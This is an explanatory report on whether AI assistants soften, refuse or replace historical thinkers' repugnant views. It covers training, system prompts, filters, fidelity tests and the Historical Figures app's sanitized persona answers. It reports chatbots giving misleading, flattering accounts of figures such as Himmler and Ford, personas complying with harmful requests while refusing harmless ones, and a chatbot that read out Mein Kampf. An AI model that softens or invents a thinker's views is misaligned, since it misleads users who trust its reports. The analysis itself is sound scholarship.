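# Harmlessness training and the accurate statement of historical thinkers' repugnant views

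## What is an assistant asked to do when it speaks for a dead thinker, and what is it trained to avoid?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary language using large language models, which learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. Developers train these models further to make their answers useful and safe. Harmlessness training is the part of this process that rewards a model for avoiding harmful, hateful or offensive output. People also ask assistants about historical thinkers, some of whom defended slavery, racial hierarchy, the subordination of women or massacre. A faithful account of such a thinker can contain sentences much like those that harmlessness training discourages. An assistant may state the view plainly, add a condemnation, decline to answer, or attribute a milder view to the thinker. If it gives the milder view, the reader may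 never learn that the view was changed.

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "What did Aristotle think of slavery?" In *Should We Cancel Aristotle?*, written for a newspaper audience, the philosopher Agnes Callard (2020) answers that he defended it as good for the slave. An assistant can give that answer in several ways, which differ in what the assistant vouches for.

### Report, quotation, impersonation and extrapolation

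Voicing means stating a thinker's views on the thinker's behalf. An assistant can voice Aristotle through an attributed report in the third person, such as "Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature." It can quote his description of the slave as "a living but separated part" of the master's bodily frame, in the translation that Callard uses. It can impersonate him by answering in the first person. Or it can extrapolate by claiming what he would say on a question he never addressed, or after further reflection. The user asks what Aristotle did think, so an extrapolation answers a different question. An assistant might still extrapolate, for instance by adding that he would surely see things differently today.

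Philosophers distinguish the content of a sentence from what a speaker does with it, which helps in sorting these forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* recounts the logician Gottlob Frege's point that someone who asserts "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has uttered the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is raining. An attributed report works the same way. Someone who states that Aristotle thought slavery good for the slave makes a claim about Aristotle, which is false if he thought no such thing, but does not assert that slavery is good for the slave.

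Quotation depends on a related distinction, between using words and mentioning them. In "Jim went to Paris" the name refers to a man; in "'Jim' has three letters" it refers to a word. The examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), which notes that philosophers dispute how to draw the line. A quoted word cannot be replaced by a synonym, because "bachelor" has eight letters and "unmarried man" does not. A quotation therefore commits the assistant to Aristotle's words, or his translator's, while a report commits it only to his meaning. "Aristotle accepted slavery" and "Aristotle defended slavery as good for the slave" are both reports, but the second tells a student much more about his view.

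Impersonation is closer to acting. An actor who says on stage that he is in the biology department isn't asking the audience to believe that he works there himself. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) extended this picture to assistants in general, describing them as playing a character that is set out in the opening text and revised during the conversation. On that view, an assistant speaking as Aristotle makes no claim of its own about slavery. It still makes a claim about what Aristotle believed, because a student who asked for his opinion will take the speech as evidence of it. Speaking in the first person removes the phrase "Aristotle argued that", which would have marked the claim as his.

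Some experimental evidence supports the comparison with an actor. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave a language model fifteen personas, ten of them historical figures, and used a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) to estimate whether the model represented a statement as true. They trained the model on 300 in-character answers for each persona. It then identified as the persona in about 98 per cent of its replies to questions about who it was, yet falsehoods that the figure would have believed moved only 0.05 of the distance from "false" to "true" on the probe's scale. The experimenters also wrote such falsehoods into the persona's replies and then objected that many experts disagree. The model stood by the claim 14 per cent of the time. This test fits one account of assertion, on which a challenged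 speaker must either defend the claim or take it back.

A more intensive kind of character training raised the 14 per cent to 62, so the comparison holds better for some ways of producing a character than for others. Sturgeon and colleagues also allow that the probe may track something like coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Their examples of period falsehoods are matters of fact, such as the existence of an ether that carries light, so how a model represents a moral claim about slavery while playing Aristotle remains an open question.

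When the assistant extrapolates, it makes a claim about what Aristotle would have said. No passage can confirm that claim directly, so its support has to come from the rest of his thought.

Whether an assistant asserts anything is disputed. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) consider cases in which an AI system generates assertions as a proxy for a person. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves nobody properly responsible for what they produce, so either they do not really speak or our notion of responsibility has to widen. The student relies on the sentence about Aristotle regardless of whether the assistant asserts it or who is responsible for it.

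### How harmlessness training works

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large pretrained model completes it with George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling and the calendar. A model that has gone through the later stages of training gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops. Pretraining text can include both defences of slavery and attacks on it, and a pretrained model may produce either.

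Developers next train the model to imitate examples of good answers. Raters, who may be people or language models working from written principles, then compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, they optimise the assistant to score highly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) outlines this step as making preferred answers more probable and unfavoured ones less so. When people do the rating, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert stresses that it adjusts whole responses rather than single words, and that the reward is at best a proxy for what the developer wants.

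This same procedure becomes harmlessness training when the raters' instructions tell them to mark down hateful or dangerous text. One draft answer about Aristotle might set out his defence of slavery flatly, while another calls him a man of his time and moves on. A rater who judges only by offensiveness will prefer the second, milder draft, whether or not it matches what Aristotle wrote. A rater who also checks accuracy may prefer the first. The effect of the training on historical questions therefore depends on the raters' instructions, which outsiders often cannot read.

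Developers have also changed what they reward. OpenAI's earlier safety training taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement used in GPT-5, which trains the model to choose among a full answer, a partial and more general answer, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an answer that clearly breaks the safety policy earns nothing, however helpful it is. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places this change within a wider shift in safety research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives.

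With this change, a student who asks a historical question may learn more from a partial answer than from a refusal, but may also fail to notice that anything is missing. The method does not call for concealment, since Yuan and colleagues give credit for transparent, well-reasoned refusals. They did not test how a model reports a philosopher's opinions. Their worked example is about igniting pyrotechnics, and more than half of their roughly 9,000 test prompts dealt with illicit wrongdoing, though some involved hate speech.

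### System prompts and output filters

Two other mechanisms can produce similar behaviour and are easily mistaken for training. One is the system prompt, a set of written instructions that a company places ahead of the user's conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It steers the model without altering its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of role-playing chatbots, reproduces a system prompt that forbids hateful content. Under this prompt, if the user steers towards unsafe material, the model is supposed to stay in character and gently lead the scene elsewhere. A chatbot playing Aristotle under those instructions might change the subject when slavery came up, without stepping out of the role. Another company could run the same model without the instructions and get a different response.

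An output filter is a separate program that checks an answer after the model has written it. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes OpenAI's moderation service, which scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories of harm, including hate, so that a company can block the response or flag the account. Such a filter can withhold an answer about Aristotle but does not rewrite it.

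Filters can also confuse mentioning offensive words with using them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) examines classifiers that flag people who repeat a hateful remark to oppose it. In one example, someone writes that they deleted a comment calling some group dumb. The writer mentions the insult without using it, but the message still contains the offensive words. A quotation from a defender of slavery poses the same problem for a classifier.

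A single odd answer in a consumer app therefore shows little about training, because the system prompt may have shaped it or a filter may have blocked a different answer.

### Refusal, caveat, softening and substitution

Fidelity is how closely a statement matches the record of what a thinker believed, how strongly and when he believed it, his grounds for it, and how widely he applied it. An assistant can depart from a plain, faithful answer in four ways. The examples below all respond to the question about Aristotle and slavery.

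| Departure | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | States openly that it will not answer | "I can't discuss arguments in favour of slavery." |
| Caveat | Adds a remark, such as a condemnation or a note on context, and leaves the statement itself intact | "He argued that some people are slaves by nature and better off enslaved. That view is abhorrent." |
| Softening | States the view as milder, more hedged or more regretful than the record shows | "He reluctantly accepted slavery as a fact of life in his time." |
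| Substitution | Puts a different view, usually a present-day one, in place of the thinker's without saying so | "He believed that all people have equal dignity and that slavery was unjust." |

Readers can see when an assistant refuses or adds a caveat. After a refusal they know to look elsewhere, and they can skip a tiresome caveat and keep the statement. They can't see softening or substitution from the answer alone, because the sentences, like those in the lower half of the table, are fluent and confident. Readers can detect the change only by comparing the answer with the original text, and the people best able to do that already know the text and have the least need to ask.

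*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) found a related kind of softening when it examined how language models narrate 500 contested historical events. It called the most common failure "sanitization", in which the prose stays authoritative while the worst facts are softened or left out. Events are easier to check than opinions, though, and a mild account of a thinker's views is not always a softened one. A reply to Callard in The Hedgehog Review (2020) reads Aristotle's discussion of slavery as a challenge to an unjust part of Greek political life. An assistant reports scholarship when it attributes this reading to its defenders, but it hides a dispute from the reader if it presents the reading as simply what Aristotle thought.

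The departures can be harder still to spot in impersonation, because a character may have his own reasons to be evasive. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that models play less moral characters less faithfully, and attributes this to safety training. The study concerns villains and morally ambiguous characters, so it only suggests how models might play a slaveholding philosopher.

### The disagreement

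The case for plain statement starts from the student's question, which was about what somebody believed. A correct answer tells the student something true about Aristotle and asserts nothing in favour of slavery. Callard adds that inequality is central to his ethics, and that a student who never hears about it has not understood them. He thought people acquired their worth by acquiring virtue, so those who could not or did not acquire it had no grounds for demanding equal respect. She also thinks that arguing with him helps modern readers find the grounds of their own belief in equality, which they cannot do if his views have been softened. On this view, softening is worse than refusal because it gives a false belief to a person who asked in good faith and has no reason to doubt the answer.

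The case for restraint is that a statement's truth does not settle whether an assistant should make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker can meet the standard of knowledge that assertion requires and still do wrong by saying something offensive or betraying a secret. Callard herself concedes that it is hard to imagine a more dangerous idea than Aristotle's, but she thinks the danger depends on the setting, and his distance from present quarrels makes it artificially easy to read him calmly. An assistant has little control over the setting. It may be answering a student, or someone who wants a polished argument for the inferiority of a living group and will delete the words "Aristotle argued that" before posting it. Many of the thinkers are also much closer to present quarrels than Aristotle is. Impersonation adds another risk, because it supplies the argument in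 the first person, with no attribution to delete. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona were at first more likely than the same models without one to follow harmful requests, except in the category of discrimination. The models with personas also refused more harmless requests. A developer who cannot tell which kind of user is asking has a reason to accept some loss of fidelity if the assistant then produces fewer arguments that can be used to justify contempt.

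## What did these thinkers hold, and what counts as stating it faithfully?

Whether an assistant's answer is faithful depends on what the thinker wrote, and some thinkers' views are easier to establish than others'. Aristotle defends slavery in a few pages that a reader can follow from start to finish. Immanuel Kant wrote about race repeatedly over more than thirty years, and scholars still disagree about his final view.

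### Aristotle's argument for natural slavery

Aristotle discusses slavery in chapters 3 to 7 of the first book of *Politics*, as part of an account of how to run a household. He begins by reporting that some people think slavery is contrary to nature, that only law separates the slave from the free man, and that slavery is therefore unjust. He doesn't name these critics, but their existence suggests that he wasn't simply repeating what every Greek believed.

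Aristotle then argues that a household needs tools, and that some tools are living. If shuttles could weave on their own, he says, masters would not need slaves. He defines a slave as a living possession who belongs wholly to the master, although the master does not belong to the slave. A slave by nature, in his definition, is a human being who by nature belongs to someone else. This definition does not show that such people exist, and Aristotle opens chapter 5 by asking whether anyone fits it. He answers in four steps.

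1. Every whole that consists of parts contains something that rules and something that obeys.
2. When the better part rules the worse, the arrangement is natural and good for both. The soul rules the body in this way, and tame animals are safer under human rule. (He adds that the male is by nature superior to the female and rules her.)
3. Some people stand as far below others as the body stands below the soul. They can do nothing better than use their bodies. They can follow reason, which animals cannot, but they do not possess it themselves.
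4. These people are therefore slaves by nature, and a master's rule over them is both just and good for them.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Someone could agree that reason should govern appetite and still deny that any class of people lacks reason of its own. Aristotle says that both reason and fact support him, but he offers analogies and very little observation. He says that nature would like to give slaves bodies fit for labour and free men bodies fit for political life, but he admits that the opposite often happens. Nobody can therefore identify a natural slave by sight, and he concedes that the beauty of a soul is invisible.

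In chapter 6 Aristotle grants that the critics are partly right, because people use the word "slave" in two senses. Some people are slaves by nature, and others only by law, under the convention that captives in war belong to the victors. The war may have been unjust, and the captives may include people of the highest rank, whom no one would call slaves in the full sense. He concludes that some actual slaves are not slaves by nature. Where the relation is natural, he writes, master and slave are friends with a common interest, and where it rests on law and force, the reverse is true.

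This concession is easy to overstate. Aristotle gives no numbers, so the text supports applying it to "some" actual slaves, but not "most". He doesn't call for anyone's release in these chapters, and he goes on to describe the just acquisition of slaves as a kind of hunting or war.

Aristotle held that a lack of reason makes someone a natural slave, and he plainly expected to find that lack mostly among foreigners. In chapter 2 he quotes a poet's line that Greeks should rule barbarians (non-Greeks), and he calls the barbarians a community of slaves. In chapter 6 he observes that Greeks dislike calling other Greeks slaves and reserve the word for barbarians. He does not mention skin colour anywhere in the argument.

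### Kant on race

Kant is best known for a moral theory that forbids using any human being merely as a means, but he also ranked human races. In 1764 he treated a carpenter's black skin as proof that what the man said was stupid. In *Kant's Second Thoughts on Race*, the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld (2007) counts this remark among his most notorious. He later wrote three essays on race, in 1775 (expanded in 1777), 1785 and 1788.

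Kant's 1775 essay classified people by traits they always pass on to their children, but it also described black people as lazy. In 1785 he discussed only physical differences and did not rank the races. In 1788 he ranked them again, with Native Americans lowest and black people just above them. He called Native Americans incapable of any culture. In a footnote he endorsed a pro-slavery argument that black people will not work well unless forced. His source was James Tobin, a merchant arguing against the abolitionist James Ramsay. Robert Bernasconi (2003), in *Will the real Kant please stand up*, points out that Kant could have read both men in the same periodical and chose to believe Tobin.

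In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant accused Europeans of conquering the lands they claimed to visit and of counting the inhabitants as nothing. He introduced "cosmopolitan right", a body of law between states and foreign individuals or peoples, which forbids settlement on land that others use unless they agree by treaty. Just three years earlier, according to lecture notes quoted in Kleingeld's *Anti-Racism and Kant Scholarship* (2024), he had told students that only black people "were created for" labour on the Caribbean plantations.

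#### Did he change his mind?

Kleingeld argues that Kant dropped his racial ranking at some point between those lectures and the completion of *Toward Perpetual Peace*. She cites several changes in his later writings. He required Europeans to make honest contracts with the peoples they met, which presupposes that those peoples could make them. He condemned the slave trade in his drafts. He credited Native Americans with courage, having earlier called them weak and inert. In his *Anthropology* of 1798, he left out the account of racial character that he had long given in lectures. She thinks he most likely dropped the ranking while reworking his political theory after the French Revolution. In *Kant's Second Thoughts on Colonialism*, she argues similarly that he endorsed European colonial rule until the early 1790s and then turned against it.

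Kleingeld's account assumes that Kant's moral principles covered everyone, so that his views on race contradicted them for years. Charles Mills rejects that assumption in *Kant and Race, Redux*. He distinguishes biological human beings from full persons and argues that, for Kant, only full persons have a complete claim to moral treatment. Huaping Lu-Adler's *Kant and Slavery* (2022) quotes passages in which Mills adds that such a flagrant contradiction would have been obvious to anyone of minimal intelligence, let alone to Kant. He thinks the simpler explanation is that Kant never meant the principles to apply fully to black people and Native Americans. Kleingeld had answered an earlier version of this argument by noting that Kant attributes personhood to every rational being and calls all the races human. She and Mills disagree about who counts as "everyone" in Kant's ethics, and a change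 of mind in the 1790s would not settle what Kant meant in 1785.

Bernasconi replied to Kleingeld in a 2011 essay. According to Govedarica and Smajević Roljić's summary in *A Critical Assessment of the Kleingeld — Bernasconi Debate On Kant's Racism* (2024), he found her conclusion comforting for Kant's defenders but not credible. Lu-Adler reports two of his reasons: Kant could grant black people a right against European traders without thinking them equal in ability, and Kant's draft remark against the slave trade did not appear in the published book.

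Kleingeld finds a condemnation of slavery in Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), but Lu-Adler reads the passage as a discussion of whether a person can sell himself by contract, which has little to do with people whom traders seized by force. She reads his mention of "the Negroes on the Sugar Islands" in that book as a warning about what an unlimited labour contract might do to a European worker. Her alternative explanation for his attacks on colonial powers is that their rivalry had begun to threaten peace in Europe. She adds that publishers reprinted his race essays between 1793 and 1799 with the racist claims intact.

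In her 2024 reply, Kleingeld puts the disputed sentences back in context. Kant complains that the Sugar Islands yield no real earnings and merely train sailors for European wars, but the complaint comes between two condemnations of European injustice. In the draft he then describes masses of people drowned at sea and whole peoples starving. She also argues that Kant rarely announced a change of mind, so the lack of a retraction proves little. She concedes that a person could consistently reject colonialism and slavery while still ranking the races. But she argues that Kant had used the ranking to justify colonial rule, claiming that other races could not govern themselves, and that he later looked forward to peaceful relations under public law among peoples everywhere.

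That inference is reasonable but indirect. Kant had omitted the ranking once before, in 1785, and it was back in print three years later, so its absence from his last works is not enough on its own to show that he gave it up. The reprints kept the old claims in circulation, though a reprint is weaker evidence of belief than a new statement. Lu-Adler's reading also has a problem, because concern for Europe does not easily explain why Kant accused Europeans of treating Americans and Africans as nothing. It is well established that Kant opposed colonial conquest by 1795, but it is still unclear whether he also gave up the ranking.

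Govedarica and Smajević Roljić go further than Kleingeld in defending Kant and deny that he was a racist at all. They point out that much of the evidence comes from students' lecture notes, which do not separate Kant's opinions from travel reports he was passing on. They argue that when Kant discussed in a 1782 lecture which Africans slave buyers preferred, he was describing the trade without approving of it. Their caution about the notes is sound, but it does not apply to the 1788 essay, which Kant wrote and published himself.

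### Hume, Jefferson, Rousseau and Luther

David Hume made his best-known remark on race in a footnote he added in 1753 to his essay "Of National Characters". He wrote that he was "apt to suspect" that black people, and all other non-white kinds of men, were naturally inferior to whites, and he claimed that none of them had ever produced a civilised nation or an eminent individual. His revised version, published in 1777, the year after his death, covers only black people and changes "never" to "scarcely ever". The revision narrows the claim without withdrawing it, so an assistant should say which version it is using. Kant cited Hume's note in 1764 and, as Kleingeld recounts, went well beyond Hume's suspicion by concluding that the difference between black and white people was "essential".

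Thomas Jefferson enslaved several hundred people over his lifetime. In Query XIV of his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, written in the early 1780s, he judged black people equal to whites in memory but much inferior in reason, and he suggested, "as a suspicion only," that they were inferior in both body and mind. He wanted Virginia to free its slaves and settle them elsewhere. In Query XVIII he described slavery as a despotism that corrupts the masters, and wrote that he trembled for his country when he reflected that God is just. A faithful answer includes both his belief in black inferiority and his opposition to slavery, because an answer based only on Query XVIII makes him sound like a believer in racial equality, while one based only on Query XIV hides that he thought slavery wrong.

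Jean-Jacques Rousseau devoted Book V of *Emile* (1762), his treatise on education, to the upbringing of Sophie, the future wife of his imaginary pupil. He held that a woman's whole education should relate to men, and that she should learn to please them, be useful to them, raise them when young and care for them when grown. He based this on a supposed natural difference between the sexes, with men active and strong and women passive and weak. He also dismissed the question of which sex is superior, because he thought each had its own purpose. Quoted alone, that remark could pass for a belief in equality, but in the same book he held that abstract and speculative inquiry was beyond women's competence and recommended that girls get used to constraint early.

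Martin Luther published *Against the Robbing and Murdering Hordes of Peasants* in 1525, during the German Peasants' War. He urged everyone who could to strike down and kill the rebels, secretly or openly, as one would kill a mad dog. He argued that the peasants had broken their oaths of obedience, plundered, and passed off their revolt as Christian. He was writing about armed rebels, not peasants in general. Shortly before, in his *Admonition to Peace*, he had blamed the lords for provoking the unrest, and in the later tract he asked for pity on people the rebels had forced to join. Yet the tract is still a call to kill, and he defended it when readers objected to its harshness.

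### Five tests of fidelity

An assistant can misstate each of these thinkers' views in more than one way, so a single verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate" doesn't identify the error. Five tests distinguish the possible errors. Four cover fidelity (content, strength, grounds, and scope and date), and the fifth covers clear attribution.

An answer gets the content of a view wrong if it calls Aristotle an opponent of slavery or says Luther wanted the peasants pardoned. It can also misstate how strongly a thinker expressed the view. Hume and Jefferson wrote of suspicions, while Luther gave something close to an order, so an assistant that reports all three in the same tone will misstate at least one.

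Aristotle defended slavery by appealing to natural slaves' supposed lack of reason, so an answer that explains his view by the needs of the Greek economy gives a historian's explanation instead of his argument. The phrase "a man of his time" also leaves out his argument, because it suggests that he absorbed the view without defending it. Bernasconi argues that nobody can use this defence before finding out what the thinker's contemporaries believed and how they responded to him. Aristotle and Kant both had critics to answer. The naturalist Georg Forster, who had sailed with Captain Cook, attacked Kant's theory of race in 1786 and, as Lu-Adler notes, ended with a protest against the cruelty of slavery. Kant replied in his 1788 essay.

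An answer can also get the scope or date of a view wrong. Aristotle's claim covered only those he considered natural slaves, not everyone who was enslaved. The 1777 version of Hume's note covered fewer people than the 1753 version. It is fair to say that Kant defended colonial rule in his lectures in the 1780s, but false to say he did so in *Toward Perpetual Peace*.

Clear attribution lets a reader tell whether each part of an answer comes from the thinker's own book, a student's notes, a later scholar's reading or the assistant's inference. Bernasconi describes how professional philosophers blur these distinctions. Bernard Williams told readers in the preface to his book on Descartes that he would offer a "rational reconstruction", but other writers drop whatever embarrasses them and present the remainder as the real Locke or the real Kant. Bernasconi calls the result "a benign, sanitized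 philosophy". In this report's terms, it is softening or substitution, which human scholars were producing long before language models existed.

A short answer can pass all five tests without including everything. An omission counts against it only if the missing part would change the reader's understanding of what the thinker believed.

#### Why exaggeration fails too

Exaggerating a repugnant view fails the same tests as softening it, though it can look like candour, especially to someone who expects assistants to be evasive. "Aristotle thought slaves were animals" gets the content wrong, since he says that they are human and can follow reason, and "Luther wanted all peasants dead" overstates the scope. Language models can exaggerate as well as soften, and when they exaggerate, a reader who corrects for expected softening will move even further from the text.

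Scholars worry about the same error in their own work. In a later book, Lu-Adler took one passage of the *Anthropology* as evidence that Kant thought "Orientals" incapable of philosophy. The passage describes people who carry a hundred camels' load of books in their heads but lack the eye of philosophy. Kleingeld objects that Kant's own examples of such people are European humanists. She also says that Lu-Adler elsewhere relied on words Kant used to describe a position he was rejecting. If Kleingeld is right, Lu-Adler attributed views to Kant that these passages don't express. An assistant could easily make the same mistake when it works from a striking sentence without the page around it.

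Exaggeration also lets the student avoid the argument. Aristotle claimed that some people are better off under the authority of others who reason better, and to reject this, a student has to say what is wrong with step 3. If the claim is exaggerated to say that slaves are animals, the student can dismiss it without thinking hard.

#### When scholars disagree

An assistant should first state what the record establishes, then say what is in dispute and who holds which view. On Kant it might answer:

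In a 1788 essay, Kant ranked the human races, with Native Americans and black people at the bottom, and endorsed an argument against freeing slaves. By 1795 he was condemning European conquest overseas. Pauline Kleingeld argues that he had given up the ranking by then, but Robert Bernasconi and Huaping Lu-Adler disagree. Kant never publicly retracted it.

"Scholars debate whether Kant was a racist" is true, but it omits Kant's 1788 essay and may suggest that the evidence is thin. A tentative compromise, such as saying that Kant became somewhat less prejudiced, would be no better, because it obscures the disagreement and none of these scholars defends that position in those terms. The assistant can still say which reading it finds stronger, provided it presents the judgement as its own.

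### Four answers to the Aristotle question

Suppose that a student asks, "What did Aristotle think of slavery?" and receives one of these replies.

A faithful statement of Aristotle's view of slavery would be: "In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. He thought that they could follow reason but did not possess it, and that a master's rule was therefore just and good for them. He distinguished them from people who are slaves only by law, such as some war captives, and granted that critics of slavery were partly right about the second group."

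A softened summary of Aristotle's view might read, "Aristotle reluctantly accepted slavery because the households of his day could not run without it. He saw that its critics had a point, and he described master and slave as friends with a common interest."

Substituted: "Aristotle held that slavery exists only by law and not by nature, and that it is therefore unjust."

Exaggerated: "Aristotle thought that all foreigners were no better than animals, and that Greeks could seize them and treat them however they liked."

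| Test | Faithful | Softened | Substituted | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Passes | Partly: he accepted slavery, but the natural slave has disappeared | Fails: he argued the opposite | Fails: he called slaves human and thought abuse of them harmful |
| Strength | Passes | Fails: the reluctance is invented | Fails: a firm statement of a view he rejected | Fails: a qualified defence becomes a licence |
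| Grounds | Passes | Fails: practical need replaces the argument about reason | Fails: these are his critics' grounds | Fails: it gives none |
| Scope and date | Passes, though it omits his remarks on non-Greeks | Partly: it places him in his period but extends "friends" to all slavery | Fails: it condemns all slavery and gives no date | Fails: it covers every foreigner and gives no date |
| Clear attribution | Passes: it names the work and credits him only with his own claims | Fails: it credits him with a reluctance he never expressed | Fails: it credits him with his opponents' view | Fails: it credits him with claims he did not make |

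The softened reply is the hardest to catch because parts of it come straight from the text. Aristotle did grant that the critics had a point, and he did call master and slave friends, though only where the slavery was natural. The substituted reply attributes to Aristotle the view of the unnamed critics in chapter 3 of the *Politics*. Even the exaggerated reply has some basis, since he called the barbarians a community of slaves and wrote that people use slaves and tame animals in much the same way. A student who searched the book for a familiar phrase could find apparent support for any of the four replies.

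Adding a caveat to the faithful reply would not change its marks, but adding "He would surely have rejected slavery had he thought further" would, because these chapters offer no direct evidence for that extrapolation.

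## Do assistants soften, refuse or replace such views?

Commercial chatbots have softened, withheld and replaced the views of historical figures, and reporters found one app that did all three. It is much harder to say how often assistants do this, because reports on deployed products describe individual answers, usually the strangest ones, and the controlled studies test fictional characters or historical events rather than thinkers' beliefs.

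### The Historical Figures app

Sidhant Chadda, a software engineer at Amazon, released Historical Figures in the first week of January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT appeared. The app used OpenAI's GPT-3 to impersonate 20,000 well-known people in text conversations, from Jesus to Adolf Hitler. Chadda chose them using Wikipedia to rank people by their prominence in their lifetimes. Apple's store listed the app under education, and Chadda hoped bored students would use it.

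Zane Cooper, a doctoral student with a master's degree in history, asked the app's version of Henry Ford about Ford's antisemitism. The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History* quotes the reply that Ford's "reputation as an antisemite is based on a few isolated incidents". The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* quotes another reply, in which Ford's anti-Jewish articles "were wrong and offensive, and I deeply regret them". Vice's *An AI Chatbot Connects You With Pol Pot, Jeffrey Epstein, and Jesus* quotes a third, which begins, "I have always believed in equality for everyone".

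These replies are unfaithful in different degrees. Ford owned a newspaper that ran anti-Jewish articles for long stretches of the 1920s, so calling this "a few isolated incidents" softens his record, and claiming he believed in equality all his life replaces it. The regret is harder to judge, because the real Ford publicly apologized in 1927 while he faced a libel suit over the articles, and historians have doubted that he meant it. The app gave only the regret, as though it were his settled view. A faithful answer could mention the apology along with its date and the lawsuit.

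The app had Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS and directed the Holocaust, say "Unfortunately, my actions went much further than I intended" and then express regret for "the terrible acts that were committed in my name". The real Himmler told SS officers at Posen in October 1943 that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history. NDTV's *AI App Faces Backlash* quotes a Twitter user who sarcastically claimed to have just learned from the app that Himmler "regrets everything he did".

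Futurism reported that a simulated Andrew Jackson, US president from 1829 to 1837, was asked whether he was a racist and answered, "I treated everyone fairly, regardless of their race". It added that he had tried to help Native Americans assimilate "while still preserving their autonomy". Futurism notes that Jackson owned almost 100 slaves at the height of his presidency. He also signed the Indian Removal Act of 1830, which led to the expulsion of tens of thousands of Native Americans from their land. The claim of equal treatment substitutes a more acceptable view for Jackson's own. The claim about Native Americans is closer to the record than it looks. In his December 1830 message to Congress, Jackson called removal benevolent and predicted that it would let Native Americans live under their own institutions and perhaps become "civilized". A faithful impersonation might well repeat that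 self-justification, but a report attributing it to Jackson would have to identify it as self-justification.

Chadda offered Ingram a similar defence in *AI bot that lets you chat with Jesus, Hitler*, an NBC News report. He said that people are not always honest and that a politician will give a political answer, so a simulated Himmler's lies might be realistic. The defence works only where the app repeats lies the figure actually told. It has some force for Jackson but very little for Himmler, who spoke with pride to his own officers about what the app had him regret.

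#### One app, contradictory answers

Cooper complained that the dead all seemed to "have hired the same PR consultants". His remark fits Ford, Himmler and Jackson, but the results of NBC's own tests were more mixed. The simulated Hitler called the killing of the Jews "a terrible mistake" but also "necessary". The simulated Reinhard Heydrich, another organiser of the Holocaust, called it a tragedy, but answered a question about Jews in general by talking about governments taking "decisive action" against threats. The simulated Pol Pot, the Cambodian dictator, defended his killings and called genocide "a necessary step". He sounded worse than the real Pol Pot, who never admitted to genocide and told an interviewer in 1997 that his conscience was clear.

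The app gave two incompatible answers when simulating Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy. In NBC's test, the simulated Davis called slavery "a necessary institution for maintaining order in the South". In the exchange that Futurism reported, he said, "No, I do not support slavery", and added that everyone should be free. Only the first answer resembles the real Davis's views. Language models' output is partly random, and the two testers may have phrased their questions differently, so neither answer alone shows what the app would usually have produced.

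Chadda also filtered the answers, telling NBC that if he detected output that was "racist, sexist or hateful in content", "I actually omit the response entirely". NBC received an error message when it asked Hitler and other Nazis for their general views about Jewish people. Chadda said he wanted historically accurate answers but did not want dead Nazis to spread hate by defending the Holocaust. Those aims conflict for Himmler, because his actual view was hateful. If the filter works as Chadda described, it would remove the accurate answer and pass the regretful one. Users could then see mostly mild answers even if the model often produced harsh ones.

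The filter can be at most part of the explanation, because it deletes text and cannot write an apology. GPT-3 generated the apologies, perhaps under instructions that Chadda did not publish. The filter also missed some text, as the answers from Hitler and Pol Pot show.

The public evidence about the app is also thin. Chadda said that users were asking 4,000 to 5,000 questions every 15 minutes. Journalists and Twitter users shared a few dozen answers at most, chosen for being absurd or shocking. These reports show that the app badly misrepresented several figures, but not how often it did so. Cooper did not think he needed to know how often to judge whether the app belonged in schools. He told The Forward that teachers should not use it "in any form", partly because it was so easy to trick. When he asked a simulated Fred Trump about playing beer pong with Senator Joe McCarthy, it described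 the game.

### Later chatbots of historical people

GPT-3 is long out of date, but developers have kept building chatbots of the dead. Khan Academy, an education charity, included simulations of Winston Churchill and the abolitionist Harriet Tubman in its classroom assistant Khanmigo. After a Washington Post writer published an "interview" with the simulated Tubman, many critics called the exercise unethical and exploitative, according to People of Color in Tech. They objected to imitating her at all, which is a different complaint from saying that the chatbot softened her views.

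An opposite case appeared in 2024 among the custom versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. Someone made a simulated Hitler partly by uploading *Mein Kampf*, and Gizmodo found that it would read out excerpts on request. OpenAI did not generally allow such impersonations, but this one was available anyway. Because the book had been uploaded, the model could copy Hitler's words instead of recalling his opinions. Reading out a passage is much easier than summarising a view fairly, however, and the Gizmodo report does not show whether the chatbot could give a fair summary.

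#### The Anne Frank chatbot

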